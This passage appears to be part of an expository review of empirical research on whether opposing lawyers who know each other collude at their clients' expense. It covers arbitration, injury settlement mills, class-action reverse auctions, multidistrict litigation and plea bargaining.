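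When the lawyers were former allies but their clients had no such history, cases ended sooner, and the clients' share prices did no better or worse than others'. If quick settlements between friendly lawyers had regularly cost both companies money, some of that loss might have shown up in the share prices. A favour that helped one company as much as it hurt the other would be harder to detect, because the analysis pooled plaintiffs and defendants.

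### Police pay in New Jersey

Gilson and Mnookin hoped lawyers would help clients escape a prisoner's dilemma. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) describes a dispute system in which hiring a lawyer was itself the uncooperative move.

From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey used final-offer arbitration when towns could not agree on pay with their police officers and firefighters. Each side proposed a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. Ashenfelter and colleagues collected 814 cases and compared how often the employer won.

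| Employer's share of wins | Union had no lawyer | Union had a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer had no lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer had a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

A lawyer helped a side whose opponent had none, but when both sides had lawyers the result was much the same as when neither did. The difference between 41% and 45% is small enough to be due to chance.

Each side had a strong financial reason to hire a lawyer. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a union's lawyer raised the pay increase that arbitrators favoured by 2.12 percentage points, and that each point was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer over time. A force of 20 officers would therefore gain between $85,000 and $127,000 for a fee of about $5,000. The employer had a similar incentive and might pay its lawyer $15,000. When both hired lawyers, they spent up to $20,000 between them and got the same result as if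 neither had.

The parties learned this gradually. In 1978, both sides had lawyers in only 30% of cases, but by the end of the period each side used one about 90% of the time. Lawyers may have done some good at first. Between 1978 and 1983, employers with a lawyer offered about 0.6 percentage points more than those without one, which brought the two proposals closer together. Ashenfelter and colleagues found no such effect after 1983.

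They report a similar result from an earlier study of court-ordered arbitration in Pittsburgh. Plaintiffs there won 60% of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer and 65% when both did. A plaintiff who paid a third of the award to a lawyer would have kept only 43% of the claim.

These comparisons could mislead if the side with the stronger case was also more likely to hire a lawyer. In the New Jersey cases, Ashenfelter and colleagues still found a benefit from having a lawyer after adjusting for what each side had proposed, but only a randomised trial could rule out this problem.

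Their analysis doesn't cover whether the opposing lawyers knew each other, and the waste would have been the same if they were strangers. High legal bills on both sides of a dispute are therefore poor evidence that the lawyers are working together. The New Jersey towns and unions could in principle have agreed not to use lawyers, as some union contracts do for certain grievance hearings, but they mostly ended up hiring them.

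### Experience and familiarity in private arbitration

A lawyer who appears constantly in the same forum gets to know its rules and its people. Knowing the rules helps every client, but knowing the people may have drawbacks as well as benefits. Studies of private arbitration between companies and their workers or customers help separate these effects, because California requires arbitration providers to publish the names of the company and the arbitrator along with the result.

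*Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*, an unfinished 2019 draft by Chandrasekher and Horton, reviews this research. In a 2011 study of 1,213 employment awards, Alexander Colvin found that a worker's odds of winning were 49% lower against an employer that appeared more than once. They were a further 40% lower if that employer had appeared more than once before the same arbitrator. A worker with a 30% chance against a one-time employer would have about an 18% chance against a repeat employer, and about 12% if that employer had also appeared repeatedly before the same arbitrator.

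The second drop looks like the effect of a relationship. Arbitrators charge by the hour and the parties choose them, so an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to favour a company that will return. But an experienced company may also pick arbitrators who already tend to agree with it, which could explain the drop without any favouritism. In either case, the company's relationship is with the person who decides the dispute, so it is a better precedent for dependence on an institution than for a bargain between opposing lawyers.

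Chandrasekher and Horton then studied 4,570 consumer awards to find out why companies that arbitrate often win more. Their success was better explained by their being large, rich companies that would win anywhere than by their learning from experience. Once they accounted for a company's lasting characteristics, each additional arbitration improved its chances very little or not at all. Studies of lawyer pairs, like those of estate agents, have to separate the effect of knowing each other from the traits of the people who meet most often.

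A lawyer's frequent appearances can help the client. *Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) covers 40,680 cases from four arbitration providers and finds that law firms that often represent plaintiffs do well too. According to the abstract, posted by the consumer group Public Citizen, hiring a lawyer with arbitration experience affected a plaintiff's chance of winning more than anything else in several types of case.

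Lawyers who bring many claims against the same companies probably face the same defence lawyers often. If they routinely gave cases away to stay on good terms, their clients probably would not win so often. But a lawyer would probably do the other side a favour in a settlement, and win rates cover only the cases that an arbitrator decided. In the draft's full set of 14,691 consumer disputes, 47% settled and 31% ended in an award. Chandrasekher and Horton also had no data on the companies' law firms, so they could not tell which lawyers had faced each other before.

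### The duty to the current client

Condlin (1992), in *Bargaining in the Dark*, argues that lawyers who negotiate can't obey both the practical and the ethical norms that apply to them. The practical norms require them to preserve their relationships with other negotiators and to get good results over many cases. The ethical norms require them to get as much as they can for the present client, if the client wants that, whatever the effect on later negotiations.

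If the lawyer for the man with the injury claim presses for the full $84,000, the defence lawyer may be less accommodating next time. If the lawyer settles for $75,000, he keeps some goodwill that may help his next client, but the injured man takes home $6,000 less and gets no benefit from that goodwill.

The duty to press on depends on what the client asks for, and a client whose lawyer calls $75,000 a good offer will probably ask for nothing more. Outsiders are unlikely to object either. Condlin points out that settlement talks are private and run by the parties, and that courts have little power or desire to intervene when negotiators agree to collude.

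Condlin thinks the conflict helps explain why lawyers exaggerate, insult each other and trade concessions by habit. A lawyer who feels obliged both to cooperate and to compete may do some of each, and compete where it is most visible. Uribe and colleagues found a similar pattern among former allies 27 years later. Fierce letters to the other side are also the easiest part of the job to fake, so they are a poor basis for a client to judge a lawyer.

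Condlin makes a strong case that lawyers have a motive to sacrifice one client for the sake of later dealings, but neither he nor the court studies measure how often they do it. There is reasonably good evidence, at least in federal civil cases, that opposing lawyers who know each other settle sooner. It is plausible that they also settle against their clients' interests, but this is largely untested, because no study here compares what a client kept after fees with what the same lawyer would have obtained against an equally able but unfamiliar opponent.

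Researchers could make that comparison using an insurer's files, which should list the medical bills, the amount paid and the lawyers on both sides. They could estimate the plaintiffs' lawyers' fees from the usual percentage. They could compare payments in similar claims where the same plaintiffs' lawyer faced familiar and unfamiliar opponents. They would need to look for both unusually low and high payments in cases where the lawyers knew each other, since an even exchange of favours would leave the average unchanged.

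## Lawyers who settle claims in bulk

Court files show when a lawsuit ended but seldom why a lawyer accepted an offer. Some lawyers have explained their reasons in interviews or under oath, and the settlement contracts of others are public. The fullest records come from lawyers who settle hundreds or thousands of similar claims. These records also contain the best-documented complaints that lawyers settle at their clients' expense.

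### Injury firms that avoid court

Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls a law firm a "settlement mill" if it advertises heavily to accident victims and settles their claims in bulk, usually without filing a lawsuit. She first described these firms in *Run-of-the-Mill Justice* (2009). The twelve she studied together settled more than 15,000 claims a year at their busiest, according to *Legal Access and Attorney Advertising* (Engstrom, 2011).

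*Sunlight and Settlement Mills* (Engstrom, 2011) describes two firms in detail. Joe Weiss ran one in San Antonio, Texas, from the late 1970s until 1996. The firm settled thousands of claims a year, mostly for sprains and whiplash after car crashes. Former employees remembered no jury trials in the 1990s, and Weiss testified that he had never tried a case before a jury. One lawyer recalled that the office had no law library, and that each desk held a pen, a notepad and an adding machine.

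Jim Rogers's firm in the San Francisco Bay Area had roughly three lawyers and five paralegals handling about 1,500 open cases. The paralegals negotiated many of the claims themselves. Clients of settlement mills often meet a lawyer only when they collect the cheque, if they meet one at all. McConnell (2010), a defence lawyer summarising Engstrom's first article, says about 0.5% of mills' cases go to trial, compared with 2.8% of traffic-accident cases in general.

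### Prices worked out with insurance adjusters

Lawyers are usually thought to settle for roughly what they expect a court to award, adjusted for cost and risk. A firm that never goes to court needs another way to value claims, and Engstrom found that settlement mills use their own past settlements. When she asked a South Carolina lawyer how he valued cases, he answered, "What I've settled 'em for before."

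Mills negotiate with insurance adjusters, the employees who settle claims for insurers. The same negotiators and adjusters deal with each other constantly and have worked out going rates over time, often based on the client's medical bills. Staff at the Rogers firm told Engstrom that they would demand five times the bills and expect to get three. One of its lawyers was content with twice the bills plus lost wages.

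Under that lawyer's formula, a driver with $2,000 in medical bills and $500 in lost wages gets $4,500. If the firm takes a third, it earns $1,500 and she keeps $3,000. Two former employees said a typical case took about five hours, which would make the fee about $300 an hour.

A negotiator's familiarity with an adjuster could also help a client. A Rogers negotiator remembered a claim whose legal deadline had passed two days earlier. He knew the adjuster "very, very well" and asked him, as a big favour, to treat the claim as if they had settled it before the deadline, and the adjuster agreed.

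This is a rare first-hand account of a favour between opposing delegates. The insurer paid the client money it could have refused to pay, and the firm avoided having to explain a missed deadline. The negotiator didn't mention giving anything in return, and he was recalling the episode years later, but an adjuster seems very unlikely to do this for a stranger.

McConnell explains that insurers have their own reasons to deal with mills: they are cheap, fast and predictable, and they bundle strong claims with weak ones. Suppose a mill has nine claims worth $3,000 each and one worth $100,000. If the insurer pays $4,000 for each small claim and $40,000 for the large one, it spends $76,000 on claims worth $127,000. Nine clients each get $1,000 more than their claims are worth, and the tenth gets $60,000 less.

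### Small claims and serious injuries

People with minor injuries may have no better choice than a mill. In a survey of Texas lawyers that Engstrom cites, 59% said they would turn down a simple car-crash case worth $3,000, even if the other driver was clearly at fault and had insurance. Mills take such cases and usually settle them within two to eight months, while many accident victims with lawyers wait more than a year. Engstrom concludes that mills serve these clients reasonably well, though their fees are high for the work involved. Most of the mills she studied charged at least a third of the settlement, and all charged a higher percentage once they filed a lawsuit.

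Clients with serious injuries fare much worse. Suppose a woman has $30,000 in medical bills, $10,000 in lost wages and a back injury that will stop her from working again. The formula gives her $70,000 because it leaves out her future losses. A jury would award $250,000, but a trial would require 300 hours of her lawyer's time and $20,000 in expenses.

| | Client keeps | Firm's fee | Fee per hour |
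|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement for $70,000 after 5 hours, one-third fee | $46,667 | $23,333 | $4,667 |
| Award of $250,000 after 300 hours, 40% fee | $130,000 | $100,000 | $333 |

The client would be $83,000 better off with the trial. With only a 50% chance of winning, she would still get $65,000 on average if the firm bore the expenses of a loss. But a firm with plenty of other clients earns far more per hour by settling.

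The firm's reputation also lowers the offers it gets. One former mill lawyer told Engstrom that some cases settled for $10,000 to $20,000 less because adjusters knew the lawyer wouldn't go to trial. Another said that when she complained about a low offer, adjusters would ask, "What are you going to do about it?"

The Rogers firm settled a claim for one client, Wilson, for $85,000. Wilson later sued the firm, and in 2002 a judge found that a reasonable jury would have awarded another $300,200. The court withdrew that ruling three months later, so it is weak evidence of the exact loss.

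A former Weiss lawyer said that claims for serious injuries took the least time, two or three hours, because insurers readily paid the driver's full policy limit. The client could hardly have got more from a driver with no other money, but a more thorough lawyer might have found someone else to sue. Engstrom mentions a Vermont case in which the court let an injured person sue the driver's great-aunt, who had paid for the car.

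Most of the harm to badly injured clients is a one-sided agency problem, because an adjuster who had never met the negotiator but knew that the firm avoided trials would make the same low offer. The going rates are closer to a precedent for collusion because the regulars on both sides worked them out together. But Engstrom didn't measure whether the same firm got less from adjusters it knew well than from unfamiliar ones.

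Her evidence shows how a badly injured client comes to accept too little, but not how often this happens. She warns that her interviewees were not a random sample and that colleagues sometimes described the same firm very differently. She also drew on disciplinary and malpractice records, which are more likely to exist for firms whose clients complained. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample of mills' files and an independent valuation of each claim.

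### The reverse auction

In a class action, a lawyer sues on behalf of everyone harmed by the same conduct. Unlike a settlement mill's clients, who hired the firm themselves, many of these people may never have heard of the case. A court-approved settlement binds every class member who hasn't opted out and ends rival class actions over the same claims. Usually, only the lawyers who negotiated the settlement collect a substantial fee.

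A defendant facing several rival suits can therefore look for the lawyer who will settle for the least. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, called this a reverse auction in *Class Wars* (1995), because the plaintiffs' lawyers compete to sell the class's claims and the lowest bidder wins.

Suppose a company has overcharged 100,000 customers and two law firms have filed class actions against it. The first firm has prepared its case well and could get $40 million, of which it would keep $10 million as its fee. The company offers $28 million and would let the firm keep $12 million of it. The second firm has done little work and would settle for even less.

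| Settlement | Company pays | Lawyers' fee | Each customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm holds out successfully | $40 million | $10 million | $300 |
| First firm accepts the larger fee | $28 million | $12 million | $160 |
| Second firm undercuts it | $20 million | $6 million | $140 |

If the first firm accepts, it gains $2 million and the customers it represents lose $14 million. The company saves the remaining $12 million. If the firm refuses, the company can settle with the rival firm, leaving the first firm with nothing and each customer with $140. Even a loyal lawyer might therefore conclude that accepting the bad offer is better for the customers.

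The lawyers in this example don't need to have met before or expect to meet again. Their deal resembles the side contract in Tirole's model, in which a worker pays a supervisor to hide faults, except that here the payment appears openly as a legal fee. It is not an exchange of favours at both clients' expense, because the company's lawyer is serving his own client well.

### Lead lawyers who keep meeting

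Courts have made it harder to bring a class action over injuries from a drug or medical device. People with such injuries now mostly file separate lawsuits, and a panel of judges can send all the federal ones to a single judge for everything before trial, a process called multidistrict litigation. Each case is supposed to return to its original court for trial, but *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (Burch and Williams, 2017) reports that the panel had sent back only 2.9% of them by the end of 2013.

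The judge appoints lead lawyers to run the litigation and negotiate for all the plaintiffs. A plaintiff can dismiss the lawyer she hired, but not the lead lawyers. The lead lawyers earn a common-benefit fee for work that helps all the plaintiffs, usually deducted from the other plaintiffs' settlements or from their lawyers' fees.

Burch and Williams recorded who held these positions in 73 proceedings over products and sales practices, which contained more than 312,000 lawsuits. Lawyers with more than one position held 62.8% of the 1,221 positions on the plaintiffs' side, and 50 lawyers held 30%. One judge gave the same 62 lawyers leading roles in four related proceedings over pelvic implants. Counting those four as one would reduce the share held by repeat players to 54.9%. On the defence side, few individual lawyers reappeared, but lawyers from firms that reappeared held 82.3% of the positions.

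Judges favour lawyers with experience, money and a reputation for cooperating. At a 2013 hearing to choose lead lawyers for a case about lithium-ion batteries, a plaintiffs' lawyer praised his group for working "collegially and cooperatively" with everyone at the defence table. When the judge asked the defendants' lawyers whether they objected to the group, one replied that he had known its members for most of his 34 years in practice and had never had a problem with any of them.

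A client might welcome such good relations, but might also worry that lawyers who need each other's support for the next appointment have a reason not to criticise a settlement. In *Mass Tort Deals*, Burch compares the way these lawyers punish defectors financially to the behaviour of a cartel. They can leave an uncooperative colleague out of profitable work, much as brokers shun price cutters in the model by Hatfield and colleagues.

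### Terms that end the litigation

A defendant wants to know that paying will end the lawsuits. Without a class action, each plaintiff has to accept the settlement individually, so defendants have relied on the plaintiffs' lawyers to persuade their clients. Burch and Williams examined the thirteen such settlements they could obtain, from ten of the proceedings, and all of them let the defendant withdraw if too few people accepted. The drug company Merck could withdraw from its settlement over the painkiller Vioxx if fewer than 85% accepted, and from its settlement over the bone drug Fosamax if even one person refused.

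Most of the settlements also required participating lawyers to recommend the deal to their clients. Some, including those for Vioxx and Fosamax, required lawyers to stop representing clients who refused. If 95 of a lawyer's 100 clients want to accept, the five who refuse could endanger the payments to the 95 and her fees from those payments. Under these terms she has to drop the five, who must then find another lawyer.

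Nearly all the settlements contained terms that increased the lead lawyers' common-benefit fees. In a separate case over Guidant heart devices, lead lawyers used the settlement to get around the judge's original fee award and gained $29.7 million. If a fee increase comes out of the plaintiffs' share, the defendant can offer it at no cost and ask for something in return, such as a smaller total payment.

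The earliest of the thirteen settlements concerned Propulsid, a heartburn drug that Johnson & Johnson stopped marketing in the United States in 2000 after reports of dangerous heart rhythms. People who enrolled gave up their right to sue, and a panel of three doctors then decided who qualified for payment.

| | First settlement (2004) | Second settlement (2005) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants considered | 4,245 | 1,767 | 6,012 |
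| Claimants who qualified | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| Paid on claims | $3.67 million | $2.85 million | $6.52 million |
| Lead lawyers' fees | $22.5 million | $4.1 million | $26.6 million |

The lead lawyers received about four times as much as the people they represented. For the first settlement, the court based their fee on the money Johnson & Johnson deposited, not on what claimants eventually received. Johnson & Johnson later took back $40 million of that deposit, and two donations used up more than $16 million. Burch and Williams found no objections to the size of the fees. In the second settlement, another 2,059 people enrolled and lost their right to sue but never submitted a claim form.

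Fewer than 1% of claimants qualified. Many may have had weak claims that would have failed in court, so the low rate doesn't prove that the lawyers betrayed them. The fee is harder to defend, because a lawyer who earns $22.5 million whether 32 people qualify or 3,200 has little financial reason to press for easier criteria.

The lead lawyers told the court that the Propulsid settlement was likely to become a template, and later settlements copied much of it. Every proceeding that produced one of the thirteen settlements had at least one of the five best-connected plaintiffs' lawyers in a leading position. The terms therefore probably spread through the network, but there is no settlement without these lawyers to use as a comparison.

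Burch and Williams acknowledge that they can't tell whether repeat players get better or worse results for clients. Another 21 proceedings in their data ended in confidential settlements, so the terms they found may not be typical. The contracts show how two sets of lawyers could both benefit at the plaintiffs' expense, but estimating how often they do so would require knowing what the plaintiffs could have got otherwise.

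### The case for experienced leaders

Someone who has taken one dangerous drug is a one-shotter facing a manufacturer that has defended many such claims. Critics accuse the lead lawyers in multidistrict litigation of colluding with each other and with the defence. In reply, Bradt and Rave (2019), in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side*, argue that multidistrict litigation gives such plaintiffs a repeat player of their own, and that it lets plaintiffs' lawyers press for favourable rules over many cases more effectively than they could in class actions or individual lawsuits. Galanter saw this ability to press for favourable rules as one of the advantages of repeat players.

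Burch and Williams accept that experience has benefits. Lead lawyers have to understand the science behind an injury, pay for years of preparation and manage thousands of claims. Experienced lawyers know what earlier cases settled for, so defendants find it harder to mislead them about what a claim is worth. They also know which colleagues do poor work, and can exclude them.

Bulk settlement saves money that the two sides can share. Engstrom cites an estimate that defending a car-accident lawsuit cost about $9,900 in 2011 prices. Settling a claim before anyone sues avoids that cost. A defendant may also pay extra, which Burch and Williams call a peace premium, to end all the litigation at once. Terms that pressure a reluctant plaintiff to settle can therefore bring the other plaintiffs more money.

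These are good reasons to appoint experienced lawyers, but they don't justify every term those lawyers negotiate. A defendant may refuse to settle unless 95% of plaintiffs accept, but that doesn't mean the lead lawyers should earn millions when hardly any of their clients qualify for payment.

### When a judge has to approve the deal

Under Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can approve a class action settlement only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Since 2018 the rule has required judges to consider whether the two sides bargained at arm's length and how much the lawyers will receive. Class members can object, and an objector can appeal.

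Objections have sometimes won claimants better terms. In a class action over hip implants, the manufacturer, Sulzer, hired a prominent plaintiffs' lawyer to design a settlement that would discourage people from opting out. Those who accepted the settlement would get a claim on virtually all the company's assets, so anyone who opted out would have to wait at least six years for payment. Burch and Williams recount that after objectors appealed, the designers removed that term and increased the benefits. The appeals court never had to rule on the original version.

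A judge's approval is a weaker check when the lawyers on both sides want it and nobody else has studied the case. Appeals courts have overturned several settlements that trial judges had approved. In *Reynolds v. Beneficial National Bank* (2002), which concerned loans against tax refunds, the appeals court found no proof of a reverse auction but thought the trial judge should have looked more closely at the signs of one.

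Rule 23(e) doesn't cover the private settlements that end most multidistrict injury litigation. The judge often has a strong interest in a settlement too. Gluck and Burch argue in *MDL Revolution* (2021) that judges in these cases have put settling on a national scale ahead of adequate representation, openness and the chance of an appeal.

Rule 16.1, the first federal procedural rule written for multidistrict litigation, took effect in December 2025. It encourages judges to hold an early conference and to ask the lawyers beforehand for their views on whether to appoint lead lawyers, how to choose them and how to pay them. These steps could reveal fee arrangements before settlement talks begin, but the rule doesn't require a judge to approve the settlement. It will probably take years to tell whether the rule has improved settlements. The Vioxx litigation took almost three years to reach its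 main settlement, and the litigation over NuvaRing, a contraceptive, took more than five.

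## Prosecutors and defence lawyers in criminal courts

Injury firms and insurance adjusters mostly settle claims in private, so researchers have had to reconstruct their dealings from interviews. Prosecutors and defence lawyers settle prison sentences in courthouse corridors and judges' chambers, where sociologists have watched them since the 1960s. Some concluded that defence lawyers work for the court, to their clients' detriment.

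The usual settlement is a plea bargain, in which the defendant gives up the right to a trial and pleads guilty in return for a reduced charge or lighter sentence. According to Merritt's *Courtroom Communities* (2022), 90% to 95% of American criminal cases end this way.

A prosecutor acts for the public rather than for a client in the ordinary sense, and the public rarely notices any one case. The defence lawyer acts for a person who may go to prison. Favours between the two lawyers could hurt either principal. The defendant may spend extra months in jail if the defence lawyer goes easy on the prosecutor, and a prosecutor who goes easy on a friend's client lets the public down. Researchers have looked almost entirely for harm to defendants.

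### Normal crimes, double agents and workgroups

In 1965 David Sudnow published a study of a public defender's office, whose salaried lawyers represent people who can't afford a lawyer. The lawyers sorted new cases by whether they were typical of their offence. In a "normal" burglary, for example, an unarmed amateur had taken something of little value. Prosecutors sorted cases in much the same way. Both sides knew the usual reduction for each type, such as a guilty plea to petty theft instead of burglary, so they only needed to argue about cases that didn't fit.

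In Sudnow's account, nobody gives anything up for anybody else. The clients at risk are those whose cases are unusual in ways a quick look at the file won't reveal.

In *The Practice of Law as Confidence Game*, Blumberg (1967) drew on many years of practising law in the criminal courts of a large city. He argued that the court co-opts defence lawyers, so that they come to put its aims ahead of their clients', and he called such a lawyer a "double agent". Defendants come and go, but the lawyer needs the cooperation of the same judge, clerk and prosecutor in later cases.

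He described in detail what the lawyer gets in return. Criminal lawyers collected their fees in advance or in instalments, because a client who has gone to prison is unlikely to pay. If the money was late, the lawyer could ask the judge to postpone the case. The judge would understand the reason and agree, and the client would stay in jail longer. Judges also let lawyers justify their fees by making stirring speeches at sentencing, and listened with an air of boredom. Afterwards the lawyer and the prosecutor chatted like old friends.

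The postponements come close to delegate collusion. The lawyer benefits while the client spends more time in jail as a result, and the arrangement depends on the lawyer's continuing relations with the court. But the lawyer's partner is the judge, who doesn't represent the other side, so this is better evidence of a lawyer's dependence on an institution than of a bargain between opposing lawyers. Blumberg didn't claim to use a rigorous method, and he didn't count how often these postponements happened.

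James Eisenstein and Herbert Jacob gave a less sinister account in *Felony Justice* (1977), their study of felony courts in Baltimore, Chicago and Detroit. They treated the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer as a workgroup whose members have different jobs but share some aims. Merritt lists four of these: reducing uncertainty, handling cases quickly, keeping the group together and doing justice. The first two alone give everyone a reason to avoid trials, which are slow and have uncertain results. A defence lawyer can share all four aims and still want the lowest sentence available.

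The regulars in each court's workgroup develop its going rates over time, according to the offence, the defendant's record and the strength of the evidence. When legislatures have passed new sentencing laws, such as mandatory minimum terms, the regulars have often applied them selectively, keeping sentences closer to the old rates than the laws' supporters expected. Going rates are a product of the regulars' relationships only in a loose sense, because two lawyers who meet in that court for the first time can use them too.

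### One plea from charge to sentence

Suppose the police catch a 24-year-old man with power tools from a neighbour's garage. He has one earlier conviction. The prosecutor charges him with burglary, because prosecutors generally start with the most serious charge the evidence will support, which lets them offer a lesser charge later.

Both lawyers see the case as an ordinary garage break-in. In this invented court, the going rate for someone with the defendant's record is six months in the county jail on a reduced charge, and the prosecutor offers that. Neither lawyer has to justify the figure, since both have seen defendants accept it dozens of times.

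The defence lawyer now has to advise the client, who will probably get a longer sentence if he goes to trial and loses. Lawyers call the difference the trial penalty. Merritt cites an estimate by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers that defendants who go to trial get sentences three times as long, on average, as they would have got by pleading guilty. At that ratio, the man would get 18 months if convicted at trial. If his chance of conviction is 80%, his expected sentence at trial is 14.4 months, compared with six under the plea. A trial would give him a shorter expected sentence only if his chance of acquittal were above two in three.

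A lawyer who had never met the prosecutor would do the same sum. The real penalty may be smaller, because it is hard to know what sentence a defendant who went to trial would otherwise have got. But even if losing at trial meant nine months instead of six, the man should still plead guilty if his chance of conviction were more than two in three. (An innocent man might reasonably refuse on principle, or because a conviction would cost him his job.)

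A defendant may need persuading to plead guilty. Blumberg had data on 724 men who pleaded guilty between 1962 and 1964 in a large criminal court, which he called by the pseudonym Metropolitan Court. The men said who had first suggested a guilty plea and who had influenced them most.

| | First suggested pleading guilty | Had the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer | 407 | 411 |
| Prosecutor | 67 | 116 |
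| Wife | 34 | 120 |
| Fellow inmates | 119 | 14 |
| Judge | 4 | 26 |
| Others, or no answer | 93 | 37 |

In 78% of cases, the lawyer had suggested pleading guilty by the second meeting. Where wives influenced the plea, Blumberg thought that lawyers had usually asked them to persuade their husbands. After pleading guilty, 373 of the men told a probation officer that they were innocent, some more firmly than others, and only 95 clearly admitted guilt.

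These figures show that defence lawyers do most of the persuading when defendants plead guilty, but a loyal lawyer would also recommend a plea if the evidence was strong and the offer was good. Blumberg conceded that bargaining probably suits guilty defendants, who get a lighter sentence. He worried more about innocent defendants, who face the same pressure to plead guilty.

The lawyer might instead ask the judge to exclude the tools from evidence because the police searched the man's car illegally. That could win the case, but it could also leave the man worse off. *The Caseload Controversy and the Study of Criminal Courts* (Nardulli, 1979) reported that in Chicago, defendants convicted at trial got markedly longer sentences if they had used delaying tactics, raised legal motions or insisted on a jury. In *The Role of Courtroom Workgroups in Felony Case Dispositions* (Metcalfe, 2016), a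 Florida public defender said that some prosecutors set the case for trial and withdraw all their offers.

Because the client serves this punishment for what the lawyer does, even a lawyer who doesn't care about staying friendly with the prosecutor has to consider whether a motion is worth the risk. Some of the difference in Chicago may also reflect the cases themselves, since lawyers have the most reason to fight when the client is facing a long sentence anyway.

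### Whether busy courts cause guilty pleas

Many lawyers and judges have attributed plea bargaining to heavy caseloads, reasoning that courts would hold more trials if they had enough time. Heumann's *A Note on Plea Bargaining and Case Pressure* (1975) tested this explanation with records from Connecticut's Superior Courts, which handled the state's more serious crimes.

Trials were already rare in the nineteenth century, and they averaged 8.7% of completed cases between 1880 and 1954. The least busy court finished 34 cases a year and the busiest 332, but after 1910 the courts with few cases took about as small a share of them to trial as the busy courts did.

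In September 1971, Connecticut gave a lower court the power to try some of the less serious felonies. The Superior Courts completed 5,213 cases in 1970–71 but only 3,004 two years later, with the same number of judges and prosecutors. The caseload roughly halved in the three busiest courts.

| Court | Cases, 1970–71 | Share tried | Cases, 1972–73 | Share tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 1,822 | 3.0% | 927 | 3.2% |
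| New Haven | 955 | 4.5% | 482 | 4.8% |
| Fairfield | 889 | 4.7% | 441 | 4.8% |

Nardulli accepted Heumann's conclusion but criticised the evidence. A court with many cases may also have many judges, and Heumann's long series didn't adjust for that. The 1971 change also altered the mix of cases. If the felonies that left had gone to trial more often than the ones that stayed, a steady overall trial rate would mean that trials had become more common among those that stayed.

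Nardulli's own test avoided both problems. He used 816 felony cases from Chicago in 1972 and 1973, which Eisenstein and Jacob had collected, and adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, the evidence and the defendant. The number of cases waiting before a judge, which ranged from 109 to 559, made no significant difference to whether a defendant pleaded guilty, to the sentence after a plea, or to whether prosecutors took the remaining cases to trial or dropped them.

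These courts were not short of time. Most judges spent two or three hours a day on the bench, and each courtroom finished about one case per working day. Nardulli concluded that judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers all preferred fast procedures and together had enough power to keep using them.

Heumann had a simpler explanation. He interviewed 71 judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, and almost all believed that 80% to 90% of defendants were guilty and that many of these had no real defence. They also believed that pleading guilty earned a reward. Public defenders in Los Angeles said much the same in Lynn Mather's *Some Determinants of the Method of Case Disposition* (1973), and called their hopeless cases "dead bang". If most defendants would lose at trial and can gain something by pleading guilty, most will plead guilty even when the court has few cases.

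Heumann's interviews were part of a larger study of how newcomers adapt to plea bargaining in three Connecticut cities. The study became a book, which *Plea Bargaining Reexamined* (1979) reviews. Heumann concluded that newcomers learn the advantages of bargaining for themselves, whether or not experienced lawyers reward them for cooperating and punish them for not cooperating. Other writers had supposed that experienced lawyers use these rewards and punishments to train newcomers to bargain.

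A heavy caseload can still make a bargain worse. The Florida defender whom Metcalfe interviewed once handled about 85 cases at the same time. *The Shadow Bargainers*, a survey of American public defenders, describes a Georgia lawyer whose client said he hadn't been driving the truck involved in the accident. The lawyer didn't investigate, explaining that with so many cases he would never get anything done if he looked into every detail. The client pleaded guilty, and a court later let him withdraw the plea.

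### Insiders and outsiders in the records

Defence lawyers who appear regularly should get worse results than those who appear only occasionally if regulars sacrifice clients to keep their place in the workgroup, and better results if friendship with the prosecutor helps clients. Court records give limited support for both ideas.

In the Chicago cases, Nardulli found that a defence lawyer's relationship with the rest of the courtroom team had a significant effect on the sentence after a guilty plea. He also noticed that the regulars gave a select group of private defence lawyers special treatment in scheduling, and that these lawyers returned the favours in kind. This is among the clearest reports of reciprocal favours in any of the fieldwork, but the favours concerned court dates, and the report does not establish whether clients received longer sentences as a result.

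In 1986 Nardulli published a much larger comparison, covering almost 7,500 felony defendants in nine court systems in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Michigan. He sorted their lawyers into insiders and outsiders. Insiders got their clients no better plea bargains than outsiders did. In three of the nine counties, insiders were less likely to get a case dismissed, so more of their clients were convicted.

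Of the study's findings, the lower dismissal rates best fit Blumberg's account. A lawyer who wanted to stay on good terms with prosecutors might well stop pressing them to drop weak cases. But insiders may also have received cases that were harder to defend, and the pattern was absent in most of the counties.

Nardulli interpreted his findings to mean that insiders help to create a court's norms, which then apply to everyone. Where the going rate for a garage burglary is six months, an outsider's client gets six months too. If he was right, comparing insiders with outsiders can't show whether the going rate is too high. All clients might be serving two months more than they would in a court where the defence fought harder, and the two groups of lawyers would still have identical results.

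### Pairs who had met before

Metcalfe came closer to measuring a pair's history of working together. The study used 905 felony cases, opened between 2002 and 2010, from a public defender's office in a large Florida county, and identified the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer in each. If familiarity makes people cooperate, cases handled by familiar pairs should have ended in guilty pleas more often and finished sooner.

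Cases took about 8.5% less time when the prosecutor and defence lawyer had met before, after adjusting for the offence, the defendant's record and other features of the case. That is about two weeks on a typical case of 158 days.

But the odds of a guilty plea were 55% lower for familiar pairs. The difference is small in absolute terms, because only about one case in 80 in that office went to trial. If unfamiliar pairs tried one case in 100, the estimate implies that familiar pairs tried about one in 45. The effect also disappeared when Metcalfe measured familiarity by the number of earlier meetings instead of whether there had been any.

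The odds of a plea were 56% higher when the prosecutor and the judge had worked together before. That result also depended on the measure, and it lost statistical significance once Metcalfe weighted the cases to reflect how rare trials really were.

Interviews in the same courthouse make both results believable. A prosecutor described some judges as friends and said he sometimes spoke to them when they were disrupting negotiations. In one case he described, a defendant turned down an offer and pleaded guilty directly to the judge. The prosecution asked for 30 years and the defence for probation, and the judge imposed eight years. The prosecutor asked why anyone would negotiate with his office after that. The public defender said she never talked to judges about cases off the record.

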